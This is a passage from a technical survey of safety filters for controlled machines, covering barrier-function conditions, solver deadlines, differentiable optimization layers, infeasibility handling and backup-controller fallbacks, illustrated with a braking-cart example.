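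The input limits restrict how large δ can be. In the spacecraft example of Ogri and colleagues, a and b are both about 0.134, T is 50 milliseconds and the reserve is 0.001, so δ must exceed 0.0144. The largest margin the thrusters can provide at every safe state is 0.0163. If T rose above about 57 milliseconds with the same reserve, no δ would meet both limits. A slow solver can therefore cause infeasibility as well as late answers.

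They simulated a two-minute approach to a target, starting almost on the boundary of the safe set:

| Filter | Barrier condition | Solves |
|---|---|---|
| Solve every 50 ms, no delay margin | temporarily violated | 2,401 |
| Solve every 50 ms, with delay margin | always met | 2,401 |
| Solve only when triggered, with delay margin | always met | 142 |

The delay caused a violation of the barrier condition, but the spacecraft stayed in the safe set with all three filters. The filter needed only four of the 142 solves for safety. The other 138 kept the command close to the nominal one. Ogri and colleagues caution that the saving is specific to this trajectory, disturbance and tuning.

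Fewer solves leave the processor more time for other work, but each solve must still finish within T. The simulation imposed the 50-millisecond delay and did not test whether a solver on a spacecraft's computer could finish in that time. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues warn that when several controllers share a processor and each computes only when triggered, they may all start at once and need more computing power than is available.

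### From iterations to clock time

The time T in such a proof is wall-clock time, the time that passes in the world while the cart keeps moving. Many results about solvers limit something else:

| Method | What it limits | What the designer still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Solver with an iteration bound | iterations | how long an iteration can take |
| Explicit formula or finite-step algorithm | arithmetic operations | how long they take while other tasks run |
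| Suboptimal or anytime MPC | nothing, since any stopping time is safe | that a feasible plan exists at the start and the program stops on time |
| Filter with a delay margin | nothing, since it takes T as given | that every answer is ready within T |

To convert a number of iterations or operations into a time, engineers need the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take on a particular processor. *ROTEC* explains that execution times on modern processors vary and are hard to predict, so engineers must estimate the worst case conservatively. Even a fixed number of iterations may not finish in time on a processor that also runs other tasks.

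A conservative estimate of a controller's worst-case execution time makes the controller run less often. Under a standard scheduling policy that always runs the task with the nearest deadline, each task's share of the processor is its worst-case execution time divided by its period, and the shares may add up to at most 1. If a controller needs up to 2 seconds per run and other tasks take 20 percent of the processor, its period must be at least 2.5 seconds.

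The same group tested an interruptible solver under this rule in *Implementing Optimization-Based Control Tasks in Cyber-Physical Systems With Limited Computing Capacity* (Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and colleagues, 2022). Two predictive controllers, each running one electric motor, shared a processor. Each controller should have run every 20 milliseconds, but a full solve took about 150, so together they could run only every 300. Compared with an ideal controller that solves fully every 20 milliseconds, the slower schedule raised the accumulated squared tracking error by 39 percent for one motor and 62 percent for the other. With the interruptible solver running every 20 milliseconds, the increases were 4 and 9 percent.

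The 150 milliseconds came from 2,000 observed runs, so it is not a proven worst case. The interruptible solver's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on that number. However, the stated constraints only kept each motor's input within a fixed range, so a feasible answer was always easy to find, while a safety layer near an obstacle may have no feasible answer.

A control loop can miss its deadline even when its solver is fast. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a predictive controller for a gimbal, a motorized mount that points a camera or sensor. The controller uses real-time iteration and should run every 10 milliseconds. In seven trials of about 18 seconds each on the real gimbal, the longest solve took 2.8 milliseconds, and the solver reported no errors. But the longest pass through the control loop took 44 milliseconds, and 100 of 12,588 passes (0.79 percent) exceeded 10 milliseconds,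 or about one every 1.3 seconds on average.

The loop also reads sensors, runs a neural network and sends the command to the motors. In the longest pass, at least 41 of the 44 milliseconds went to something other than the solver, so a faster solver would not have prevented that overrun. These figures leave out some of the delay because the timer stopped before the program wrote its log. Lu and colleagues therefore call 100 solves per second the nominal schedule, not a hard real-time guarantee, which would require every pass to meet its deadline.

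### Average times and the worst case

Average solve times are a poor guide to the longest ones. Hajieghrary and colleagues ran their driving controller in 150 traffic scenarios, with a new plan due every 100 milliseconds. They first ran IPOPT without a time limit, then repeated the scenarios with a limit of 90 milliseconds.

| Solve time (ms) | No limit | 90 ms limit |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 28.4 | 28.5 |
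| Mean | 77.6 | 39.6 |
| 99th percentile | 1,080 | 96 |
| Maximum | 5,740 | 104 |

The median solve times are almost identical, but the maximums differ by a factor of 55. Without the limit, even the mean is below 100 milliseconds, but the slowest solve took nearly 6 seconds. A car at 15 metres per second travels 86 metres in that time.

Even with IPOPT's time limit set, the slowest solve missed the 100-millisecond deadline. IPOPT checks the limit only between iterations, so it finishes any iteration it has started. The limit also counts processor time, which does not advance while the processor works on another program. Processor time and elapsed time agreed closely in this test, which used one solver thread on a powerful workstation, but they could differ much more on a shared computer in a vehicle.

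Early stopping itself did little visible harm. In 40 of the scenarios, Hajieghrary and colleagues cut the solver's time limit to 30 milliseconds, and 55 percent of solves then stopped early. Average compliance with the safety and traffic rules was still within 0.14 percentage points of the recorded human drivers' average. However, a few dangerous situations might barely change this average, and compliance with some rules was lower in the hardest of the full 150 scenarios.

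The driving results without a limit are even less informative about late answers. About 5 percent of those solves took 230 milliseconds or more, yet the controller switched to its fallback, a gentle braking command, in only 0.58 percent of them. The simulation must therefore have paused for most of the late answers, whereas real traffic keeps moving while the solver runs.

Hajieghrary and colleagues found that long solves were concentrated in the hardest scenes, where the controller departs most from the recorded drive. An average over ordinary driving includes few such scenes, so it understates the delay when a safety layer has the most to do.

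Ruling out rare delays takes many measurements. The test without a limit comprised 28,131 solves. Even if all of them had met the deadline and been independent, the true miss rate could still be as high as about one in 9,400 at 95 percent confidence. At ten solves per second, that is one miss every 16 minutes. Successive solves in one scene are not independent, so the evidence would be weaker, and several misses could occur in a row. Hajieghrary and colleagues accordingly make no hard real-time claim, which they say would require worst-case execution time analysis and a deadline mechanism outside the solver.

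## Optimization layers inside neural networks

Most of the safety layers described so far correct a network that was trained without them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions*, warn that such corrections can be myopic, with unpredictable long-term effects. In their numerical experiments, controllers trained together with a barrier-function layer performed better than one with a separate filter.

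An optimization layer makes this joint training possible. The network's earlier layers supply the numbers that define an optimization problem, and the layer outputs the solution that a solver finds. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) built such a layer from a QP and showed how to compute exact gradients through it. In one experiment, a network with this layer learned to play 4×4 Sudoku from examples, without being given the rules.

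Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) applied the idea to robots in *OptLayer*. They first trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target, with only a penalty to discourage it from hitting an obstacle. With the smallest penalty, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, and with a penalty 50 times as large, it stayed near its starting position. Their layer instead replaces each proposed action with the closest one that satisfies the constraints, so the arm can learn without colliding.

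### How a gradient passes through a solver

Training a network requires computing how a small change in each parameter would affect the final error. An ordinary layer is a formula that can be differentiated directly. An optimization layer uses a solver, which loops until a test succeeds, so the layer instead differentiates the conditions that hold at the solution, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions.

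Take the cart at p = 1 and v = −1. Let q be the acceleration the network proposes and b the acceleration the barrier condition requires, which is 0.5 at a gain of 1. Leaving out the input limits for now, the layer minimizes ½(a − q)² subject to a ≥ b. With λ for the constraint's multiplier, the KKT conditions are

a − q − λ = 0, λ(a − b) = 0, a ≥ b, λ ≥ 0.

For q = −1 and b = 0.5, the solution is a = 0.5 with λ = 1.5. If q and b change slightly, both equations must remain true, so the changes satisfy

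da − dq − dλ = 0 and (a − b)dλ + λ(da − db) = 0.

Here a = b, so the second equation reduces to da = db. Raising b by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, and changing q has no effect. If the network produces q = 0.8 instead, the constraint is inactive and λ = 0. The same equations then give da = dq, and changing b has no effect.

Larger problems lead to a system of linear equations in the same way. *A Penalty Approach for Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2026) gives that system for strictly convex QPs and replaces it with a smaller one based on a smoothed penalty.

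At q = b, both λ and a − b are zero, so the second equation becomes 0 = 0 and the gradient is not unique. This is a minor problem because the layer is differentiable at all but a negligible set of points if the QP is strictly convex. *A Hybrid Learning-to-Optimize Framework for Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming* (2025) restates this result, which is a theorem of Amos and Kolter.

A zero gradient causes more trouble. At q = −1, small changes to q leave the output at 0.5, so an error computed only from the output gives the network no direction for improving its proposal. Paulus, Martius and Musil (2024) observe in *LPGD* that such degenerate derivatives often make the gradients of embedded optimization problems uninformative, and they compute more useful replacements.

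### When the network also sets the constraints

In an ordinary safety filter, the network controls only q, because b comes from the barrier function and the model of the machine. An optimization layer can let the network set b as well. At p = 1 and v = −1, the cart's barrier condition with gain α is a ≥ 1 − α/2. If an expert driver brakes at 0.3 in this state, training can raise α from 1 to 1.4, so that the layer allows gentler braking.

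Letting the network set the constraints can also make the problem infeasible. Suppose the network outputs b directly, the cart can brake at no more than 1, and one training update moves b to 1.2. No acceleration satisfies both constraints, so the KKT conditions have no solution to differentiate, and training has no gradient to bring b back. *Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2024) therefore explicitly assumes that the QP is feasible.

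OptNet avoids the problem by construction, as Bambade, Schramm and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Augmented-Lagrangian Techniques for Differentiating over Infeasible Quadratic Programs in Machine Learning*, explain. If the constraints are Cy ≤ d, the network does not learn d itself. It learns a point z and a vector w, and sets

d = Cz + exp(w).

The exponential is always positive, so y = z satisfies every constraint whatever the network learns. However, d can't be set independently of training. The method therefore can't be used for a safety layer's input limits, which are fixed. The cart's braking limit, for example, is 1 whatever values z and w take.

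### A safe output and a safe run

If the solver succeeds, an optimization layer guarantees that its output on that pass through the network satisfies the constraints it was given. A closed-loop guarantee must hold in every state the machine reaches, so it requires all five premises. The best-known barrier-function layer shows how easily the two guarantees are confused.

*BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) ends a neural network with a QP that contains high-order barrier conditions and input limits. Earlier layers produce the QP's objective and the gains in its barrier conditions, so the gains can adapt to the surroundings. The only condition stated in the paper's safety theorem is that the gains are Lipschitz continuous functions of the network's input. According to the proof, this makes each function in the chain a valid CBF, and safety follows.

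But the proof does not show that the QP has a solution within the input limits. A constant gain of 1 is Lipschitz continuous, yet the earlier comparison of gains showed that it can make the cart's QP infeasible at 2 metres per second. The theorem also assumes that the barrier function is valid, and training can violate that assumption because it changes the gains.

Changing the gain also changes the admissible set. At p = 2 and v = −1.5, the function ψ = v + αp equals 0.5 when α = 1. If the network lowers α to 0.5 at the next step, ψ drops to −0.5, and the cart is outside the admissible set although it has hardly moved. The full barrier condition includes a term for the gain's rate of change, but Xiao and colleagues set this term to zero in their robot experiments.

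In those experiments, a simulated robot learned to drive around an obstacle with a radius of 6 metres. When Xiao and colleagues enlarged the obstacle after training, an ordinary network hit it. BarrierNet and a barrier QP with fixed gains both avoided it, and BarrierNet stayed closer to the expert's path. In a separate test, cars merged from two roads, and each had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. BarrierNet could fall slightly below this limit when it imitated an expert that drove exactly at the limit. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the time between samples, which they list as a limitation, but they do not list infeasibility as one.

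Later papers handle the missing feasibility premise in different ways. *Opt-ODENet* (Miao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a valid barrier function is known and leaves the input limits out of the QP, so the layer may output commands that the machine cannot carry out. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) adds a sufficient condition for the QP to be feasible and includes feasibility in the training objective. Derajić states feasibility along the closed-loop trajectory as a separate premise, alongside a barrier function that is valid under the input limits and a certified set that contains no failure states.

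### When the layer returns no number at all

In the failures above, the solver receives a well-formed problem that has no solution. A network can also produce constraints that are numerically degenerate. For example, the equations x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ + 1.0001x₂ = 2 describe almost parallel lines that meet at x₁ = −9,999 and x₂ = 10,000. If the coefficient 1.0001 becomes 1, the matrix of coefficients is singular and the equations have no solution. A program that tries to compute one may return NaN, the floating-point code for "not a number".

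The condition number measures how close a matrix is to being singular. It is the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its smallest, which are roughly the most and the least that the matrix can stretch a vector. It is about 40,000 for the two equations and infinite for a singular matrix.

In *Beyond NaN*, Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker could exploit this. In their speed-planning test, one of three, a network read a traffic sign and the state of a simulated car, and turned the sign's rule into equality constraints. A QP then chose the car's acceleration and target speed. The attacker knew the whole network but could change only the image of the sign. The most effective of the three attack methods tested made the layer's output undefined in every case.

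The defense adds a step before the solver. This step computes the singular values of the constraint matrix and, if the condition number exceeds a chosen bound B, raises the smallest singular values until the condition number is within the bound. With B set to 2, 10, 100 and 200, none of the attacks produced an undefined output. The step takes less time than the optimization.

But the repaired matrix describes slightly different constraints, so the output may not satisfy the original ones. Wong and colleagues prove that the relative error in the solution is at most the original condition number divided by B. If the condition number is 1,000 and B is 100, the bound is 10, or 1,000 percent, and for a singular matrix there is no bound. The car then receives a number, but following it may violate the sign. Wong and colleagues suggest passing the error estimate on so the rest of the system can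 accept or reject the answer.

Wong and colleagues argue against the alternative of replacing every undefined output with a default action such as braking. They say the safest action on a highway depends on the speed of the car in front, the need to change lanes and other circumstances, so no fixed rule can cover every context. This is a good argument against a single default action, but it does not rule out a backup that takes the current state into account.

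Degenerate constraints can also appear without an attacker. In the speed-planning test, the average error on ordinary data was about 7,900 without the defense and between 7 and 1,400 with it. The results without the defense varied widely over 30 training runs, so a few very bad runs probably account for most of the difference. Wong and colleagues also found that library functions sometimes returned a wrong answer for a singular matrix instead of an error. A check for NaN would miss these wrong answers.

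### Relaxed constraints and usable gradients

If the constraints contradict one another, a layer can still return an answer by relaxing them. *Learning to Solve Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programming with Neural Networks* (2026) adds slack variables to a chain of QP layers so that each QP is feasible. *A Hybrid Learning-to-Optimize Framework* proves that, under mild conditions, its slack-based layer returns a point with the smallest possible constraint violation.

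QPLayer, by Bambade and colleagues, handles convex QPs, whose constraints are linear. When a QP is infeasible, QPLayer shifts the constraints by the smallest amount, measured by the sum of squares, that makes them consistent. It then solves the shifted problem and computes a generalized gradient. The aim is to let a layer be infeasible during training but feasible when deployed. This is reasonable if the constraints are the same for every input, but if they depend on the input, feasibility on the training data does not prove feasibility on new data.

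When a safety layer's constraints conflict, it matters which ones may shift. Suppose the cart's input limit requires a ≤ 1 and its barrier condition requires a ≥ 1.2. The smallest shift moves each bound by 0.1 and gives a = 1.1, which is more than the brakes can deliver. The input limit has to stay fixed, which gives a = 1 and violates the barrier condition by the full 0.2.

*ELASTIC ODYN* (Papatheodorou, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) presents a QP solver that supports this choice directly. QPLayer can do the same with additional variables. Elastic ODYN puts a quadratic penalty on the violation of each relaxed constraint, which keeps the optimality conditions smooth enough to differentiate. An exact penalty would create kinks in them.

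At b = 1.2 the cart's command stays at 1 when b changes slightly, so the command's gradient alone is not enough for training. The violation, b − 1, does change with b. Papatheodorou and colleagues therefore make the violations available as outputs, which the designer can include in the error that training reduces.

A designer of a safety layer should be careful with this signal, because training can reduce the violation by weakening the constraint. A steep gain can keep the problem feasible when a collision is already unavoidable, as in the example of the cart with a gain of 5. A network that learns to avoid infeasibility could therefore learn to choose such a gain, and no violation would be recorded until shortly before the cart crashed. Restricting the gain to verified values would prevent this.

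Papatheodorou and colleagues tested their solver on a standard set of difficult QPs and compared it with the relaxed modes of two other solvers. The table shows each solver's failure rate.

| Solver | Hard constraints, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Relaxed, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Relaxed, tolerance 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODYN | 15.5% | 3.9% | 15.5% |
| ProxQP | 40.8% | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| Gurobi | 15.5% | 10.7% | 7.8% |

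Elastic ODYN was the most reliable solver at the looser tolerance, which its developers consider typical for robotics, and the least reliable at the tighter one. They attribute most of this deficit to two numerical refinements that the other solvers have and Elastic ODYN lacks. So even though relaxing the constraints guarantees that a solution exists, the solver can still stall. Elastic ODYN solved all five of the small infeasible problems its developers designed, while Gurobi solved two and ProxQP none.

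Across about 800 cases, the layer's gradients were compared with finite-difference estimates. The average relative error was below 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ in all six groups of problems, three of which were infeasible. Another test used the layer to estimate the mass, center of mass, friction and force limit of a four-legged robot from 36 force readings. At the initial guess, no set of forces could balance the robot in any of the 36 poses. The layer relaxed the balance equations but kept the friction and contact limits as hard constraints. QPLayer converged about as well on this task, but its gradients were much less accurate.

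In a walking task for a four-legged robot, the hard-constrained methods stalled, while the elastic version found a usable motion in which the feet sank slightly into the ground. A humanoid given two contradictory targets settled halfway between them when both were relaxed. When only one was relaxed, it reached the other. All of these tests ran in simulation, where a foot sinking into the ground is harmless. On a real robot, a similarly small violation of a collision constraint could mean contact with a person.

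### Layers that never leave the permitted set

Other layers produce only outputs that satisfy the original constraints, provided such outputs exist. One approach needs a point known to lie inside the permitted set. If the network's proposal is outside the set, the layer moves from that point toward the proposal and stops at the boundary. Suppose both components of a command must stay between −1 and 1, and the network proposes (2, 1). Starting from (0, 0), the layer returns (1, 0.5). This satisfies the constraints but changes the proposal more than necessary, because the nearest permitted command is (1, 1).

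Wang, Fang and Zhang (2026), in *DiffSlack*, review several such methods and add their own.

| Method | Constraints it covers | When the output satisfies the original constraints |
|---|---|---|
| LOOP-LC | linear | always, given a point inside the set |
| HardNet | linear, may depend on the input | always, by a closed formula |
| RAYEN | linear, convex quadratic and some other convex types | always, given a point inside the set |
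| PiNet | convex, may depend on the input | once its iterations converge |
| DC3 | nonlinear | if enough correction steps of a suitable size succeed |
| DiffSlack | nonlinear inequalities | if its iterations converge |

None of these methods can satisfy constraints that contradict one another. The need for an inner point is also a limitation at the edge of the safe set, where the cart may have only one permitted command and therefore no inner point.

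DiffSlack turns each inequality g(y) ≤ 0 into the equation g(y) + s² = 0. The network predicts both y and s, and an iterative method then moves them toward a solution. Any exact solution satisfies the inequality, because s² cannot be negative. Wang and colleagues used the layer to plan vehicle paths under 200 nonlinear constraints, with a higher success rate than earlier learning-based methods, and drove a real vehicle along the planned paths. But they assume that a feasible path always exists, and their convergence result holds only near the feasible set. The method also has a fixed iteration limit, so the layer can stall like other nonlinear solvers.

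In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) present a layer that guarantees a permitted output after any fixed number of steps. The layer handles a single constraint, that the output must lie in an ellipsoid with a known center and a nonempty interior. It starts at the center, and each of its blocks takes one step toward the network's proposed output while a penalty pushes it away from the boundary. They prove that with suitable step sizes no step can leave the ellipsoid, and they bound the distance between the layer's output and the permitted output nearest the proposed one.

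For the cart at p = 1 and v = −1, the permitted accelerations run from 0.5 to 1, and the center is 0.75. If the network proposes −1, the rule moves one seventh of the way from the center to the proposal, so the first block lands exactly on 0.5. An elongated ellipsoid requires more blocks. In simulated drone flights, using ten blocks instead of one reduced the average distance to the nearest permitted acceleration from about 1.4 to 0.1 metres per second squared.

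A fixed number of steps also makes the computing effort predictable. On a laptop processor, the policy and its layer took a median of 22 microseconds per command, compared with about 0.8 milliseconds for the predictive controller that served as the expert. These medians do not replace a worst-case analysis.

The drone had to fly through narrow mazes using distance measurements. To prevent the vanishing gradient described earlier, Findeisen and colleagues added a second error term that compares the network's own proposal with the expert's command. The table shows how many of 108 flights reached the goal.

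| Training examples | Trained with the layer | Layer added after training | No layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 102 | 90 |
| about 83,000 | 96 | 102 | 102 |

None of the flights in this table hit a wall, and those that did not finish ran out of time. Training with the layer helped only when data was scarce. In one flight with the layer added after training, the drone stopped before a bend. Its measurements then stayed the same, so the filtered command stayed at zero and the drone was stuck at an undesired equilibrium.

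The layer's safety benefit is clearer in other tests. Before training, every flight without the layer hit a wall. Adding it prevented these collisions, but still no flight reached the goal. On 72 further mazes, a policy trained on the smallest data set hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. The layer prevented all 18 collisions, but fewer flights reached the goal.

Unlike the BarrierNet theorem, this design includes an argument that a permitted command will exist at the next step. A planner covers the route with overlapping cells that each limit position and velocity together. From any state in the current cell, the accelerations that keep the next state in the cell form a nonempty ellipse. A speed limit in each cell also keeps the drone clear of the walls between updates. The closed-loop guarantee therefore depends on both the cells and the layer, and holds only when the drone moves as the model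 predicts. When Findeisen and colleagues simulated wind gusts, some drones left their cells even though every acceleration the layer returned satisfied its constraint.

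## What the system does when the optimizer gives no usable answer

The machine carries out some command at every control step, even when the solver has reported infeasibility, stalled or run out of time. The fallback is the rule that chooses the command in these cases. If the designers don't choose a fallback, the motors typically keep following the last command they received.

When a collision is already unavoidable, as it is for the cart at p = 0.5 and v = −1.2, full braking can only soften the impact. A safe command may still exist after a stall or a timeout, or when a badly chosen α makes a QP infeasible at a state from which the machine could stop. In those cases, the layer has to get a safe command some other way.

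### One failed solve and its possible fallbacks

One example is the cart whose predictive filter plans four half-second steps. At p = 2 and v = −1, the filter accepted a nominal command of −1 because three steps of full braking could follow. Half a second later, the cart is at p = 1.375 and v = −1.5 and needs 1.125 metres to stop. Suppose the solver returns nothing usable from this point on, while the main controller keeps commanding −1.

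| Fallback (acceleration) | What happens to the cart | When the fallback is safe in general |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command (−1) | hits the wall at 2.24 m/s | the old command stays safe until the next answer arrives |
| Clip the nominal command to the input limits (−1) | hits the wall at 2.24 m/s | the main controller is safe without a filter |
| Shut down the motor (0) | hits the wall at 1.5 m/s | the unpowered machine stays in the safe set |
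| Brake to a standstill (1) | stops 0.25 m from the wall | the machine has room to stop, and standing still is safe |
| Apply the input that raises h fastest (1) | stops 0.25 m from the wall | h is a valid CBF, and no other barrier requires a different input |
| Follow the rest of the last plan (1, 1, 1, then 0) | stops 0.25 m from the wall | the plan was safe, the constraints are the same and the model is accurate |
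| Switch to a backup controller (1 until the cart stops) | stops 0.25 m from the wall | from the current state, the controller leads safely to a set where it can keep the machine |
| Hand over to a person (0 until the person acts) | hits the wall unless the person brakes fully within 0.17 s | something else keeps the machine safe until the person takes control |

Holding the last command fails after a single missed step. Half a second later the cart is at p = 0.5 and v = −2, and even with full braking from then on, it hits the wall at 1.7 metres per second. Clipping doesn't help either, because the command of −1 is already within the motor's input limits, which don't account for the wall.

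If h is a valid CBF, the input that raises h fastest is a better choice because it satisfies the barrier condition throughout the safe set. The layer can find this input without a solver, as in the feasibility test of Autenrieb and colleagues. With the candidate h = p, however, the acceleration has no immediate effect on h, so the rule doesn't select a command. For the robot heading into a corner, the best input for avoiding one wall pushes it toward the other.

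Braking suits the cart because it can safely stand still. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a robot arm without power may fall under its own weight. Wong and colleagues object to a fixed default action because the safest action depends on the traffic, and their objection applies here too.

A person who is handed control needs time to notice the problem and react, so the system needs another fallback to cover that time. For example, the cart can brake by itself, and the person can take over once it has stopped.

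### Following the rest of the last plan

The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger has this fallback built into its algorithm. At each control step:

1. The filter tries to solve its problem with the full horizon of N steps. If it succeeds, it applies the first planned input and records the time.
2. If the problem is infeasible, the filter solves it with a shorter horizon: N − 1 one step after the last success, N − 2 after two steps, and so on. It applies the first input of the shorter plan.
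3. If the full problem has stayed infeasible for N steps, the machine is in the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over.

If the model is exact, the shorter problem always has a solution, because the remaining steps of the last plan solve it. For the cart, the successive plans are three steps of full braking, then two, then one.

The filter needs this mechanism because its terminal set doesn't have to be control-invariant. The terminal controller must keep the machine within its limits forever, but the state may leave the terminal set. In the pendulum experiment, the set contained angles up to 30 degrees from hanging and speeds up to 30 degrees per second, and the terminal controller applied no torque. A pendulum swinging outward at 30 degrees leaves this set without breaking any limit. The full problem can therefore become infeasible while the old plan remains safe.

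This algorithm responds to infeasibility with another solve, which may not help if the solver has stalled or time has run out. The layer can skip the second solve and apply the stored inputs directly if the model is exact, but this can fail if the model is inexact. Suppose the cart's brakes deliver 0.9 instead of 1. After the three braking steps in the stored plan, the cart is 0.14 metres from the wall and moving toward it at 0.15 metres per second. The plan then sets acceleration to zero, so the cart rolls into the wall. A controller that brakes until the measured speed is zero would stop the cart 0.125 metres from the wall.

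Wabersich and Zeilinger handle model error by tightening the constraints along the plan and solving again from the measured state. If, with a chosen probability, the model error always stays within a sufficiently small bound, their theorem guarantees safety with that probability. To show that the shorter problem has a solution, the proof uses a feedback policy that steers the machine back toward the old plan. The algorithm doesn't need to compute this policy, because the solver finds a suitable plan. A layer without the second solve would need the policy in explicit form.

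### What a backup controller proves

A backup controller has a backup set, a usually small region where it can keep the machine indefinitely. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes how to expand this region. The layer simulates what would happen if the backup controller took over from the current state for T seconds. The state belongs to the expanded region, called the implicit safe set, if the simulated path stays within the safety limits and ends in the backup set.

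One of their examples is essentially the cart, with full braking as the backup controller. The backup set contains the states in which the cart stands still or moves away from the wall. Braking reduces the cart's speed by 1 metre per second every second, so a cart moving toward the wall is in the implicit safe set if p ≥ v²/2 and its speed is at most T. If T is at least the cart's top speed, the implicit safe set is as large as possible.

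Every state in this set has at least one safe input, the backup command. If the machine applies that command for a moment, it moves a little further along the path that the layer simulated, and the rest of the path is still safe. Once the machine reaches the backup set, it can stay there. The new state is therefore also in the implicit safe set, and the same argument applies there. The designer doesn't need a formula for the set, because simulating one path is enough to test whether a state belongs to it.

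A backup CBF filter applies the nominal command when it can, because always applying the backup command would be safe but useless. The filter calculates how each point on the simulated path would shift if the current state changed slightly. It uses this to impose a barrier condition at many points along the path and another on the backup set at the end. A QP then finds the command closest to the nominal one among the permitted commands that satisfy all of these conditions.

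### Why the QP can still be infeasible

At p = 1.375 and v = −1.5, the cart can stop with 0.25 metres to spare. Suppose the filter uses h = p and α(h) = h. At the first point of the path, which is the cart's current position, the barrier condition requires v ≥ −p, but −1.5 is less than −1.375. No acceleration can change this, so the QP is infeasible even though full braking is safe.

The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall at each point, whereas the backup controller only ensures that h stays nonnegative. The two are compatible only if α allows h to fall as fast as it does under the backup controller. For the cart, α(h) = √(2h) is sufficient, because a cart that can stop in time never moves toward the wall faster than √(2p). No constant c makes α(h) = ch work throughout the set, because a cart that can only just stop in time requires c ≥ 2/|v|, which grows without limit as the cart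 slows down.

van Wijk and colleagues accordingly state only that suitable functions exist. Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints*, point out that such existence results don't provide a procedure for finding the functions, and show what can go wrong. Their counterexample is a double integrator that must stay between −1 and 1 with an acceleration of at most 1 in either direction. The backup controller steers it toward the origin, and the filter imposes 42 constraints along a two-second path. With α(h) = h/2, the QP is infeasible at some states inside the implicit safe set. Optimal-decay relaxation, with a single added variable for all 42 constraints, made it feasible throughout the set.

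*Uniform Feasibility For Smoothed Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Alan and De Schutter, 2025) guarantees feasibility in advance by combining the conditions into one. Its barrier function is a smooth approximation of the smallest margin along the path. A separate condition at each point can reject full braking because the cart's current distance from the wall is shrinking. But the smallest distance along the braking path is 0.25 metres, reached when the cart stops, and this doesn't shrink while the cart brakes. In general, that smallest distance is p − v²/2, the barrier function that worked for the cart from the beginning.

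Their theorem makes the smoothed function a valid CBF if the approximation is close enough and:

- the backup set is closed and bounded, and the backup controller pushes the state strictly inward everywhere on its edge;
- the backup controller also moves the state strictly inward wherever the boundary of the original safe set meets the region from which it reaches the backup set in T seconds.

The second condition is strict enough to rule out a braking cart that stops just as it touches the wall, because the cart isn't moving away from the wall at that moment.

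In Alan and De Schutter's example, a double integrator with an acceleration limit of 2 had to keep its position plus twice its velocity above −1. They tried gains of 0.01, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The ordinary backup QP was sometimes infeasible at every gain below 1, while the smoothed version always had a solution. Smoothing lowered the smallest margin by at most about 0.002, so the filter excluded very little of the safe set. However, they checked the second condition and the constants in the theorem on a grid of states, so the certificate for this example is numerical.

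Even without such a theorem, a layer whose backup QP is infeasible can apply the backup command itself. The argument that this command keeps the machine in the implicit safe set doesn't involve α. Applying the command requires no optimization, and the layer has already simulated the resulting path.

The filter of van Wijk and colleagues doesn't need a QP solver even in normal operation. It mixes the nominal and backup commands, using a formula to find the smallest share of the backup command that satisfies the barrier conditions. If α is unsuitable and no mixture satisfies them, using only the backup command is still safe. They tested the filter on a simulated aircraft flying toward a forbidden area, with a level turn as the backup maneuver and circular orbits clear of the area as the backup set. A simpler method that set the share according to the remaining margin also kept the aircraft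 out, but made it roll back and forth along the border. The new filter didn't cause these oscillations, and it had to integrate only 24 differential equations per step, compared with 72 for the backup QP.

All of this relies on the simulated path being accurate. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to machines subject to unknown disturbances. The backup controller must keep the machine in the backup set under every disturbance up to a known size. The filter estimates the current disturbance, includes it in the simulation and adds a margin for the remaining error. It also needs a bound on how fast the disturbance can change, because the simulation keeps the current estimate constant for the next T seconds.

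### Switching instead of correcting

A layer can also leave the nominal command unchanged until it has to replace it completely. In the Simplex architecture and other forms of run-time assurance, a monitor switches control of the machine between an unverified controller and a verified backup that performs less well. The main difficulty is switching early enough for the backup to keep the machine safe.

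Model predictive shielding, which Lunardi and colleagues review, makes this decision by simulation. Before applying the nominal command, the layer predicts the next state and simulates the backup controller from there. If the simulated path safely reaches a known control-invariant set, the machine applies the nominal command. Otherwise it applies the backup command for one step. At p = 2 and v = −1, the shield accepts the cart's command of −1 because full braking could still stop the cart safely half a second later. At p = 1.375 and v = −1.5, it rejects the same command and brakes instead, because the next state would be p = 0.5 and v = −2, from which the cart could not stop safely.

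If a check doesn't finish in time, the layer can apply the backup command, because the previous check already covered the current state. The backup controller needs no separate proof, because the layer tests it at every step. But each test may have to simulate a long period. Lunardi and colleagues add that the nominal controller doesn't take safety into account, so the backup may take over often and reduce performance.

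*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulated test with a region that engineers verify in advance, a recovery tube around a reference path. Everywhere inside it, the recovery controller keeps the machine within the limits and brings it closer to the reference at an exponential rate γ. Distance is measured with a specially constructed metric. If it is d at the switch, it is at most d·e^(−γt) after t seconds.

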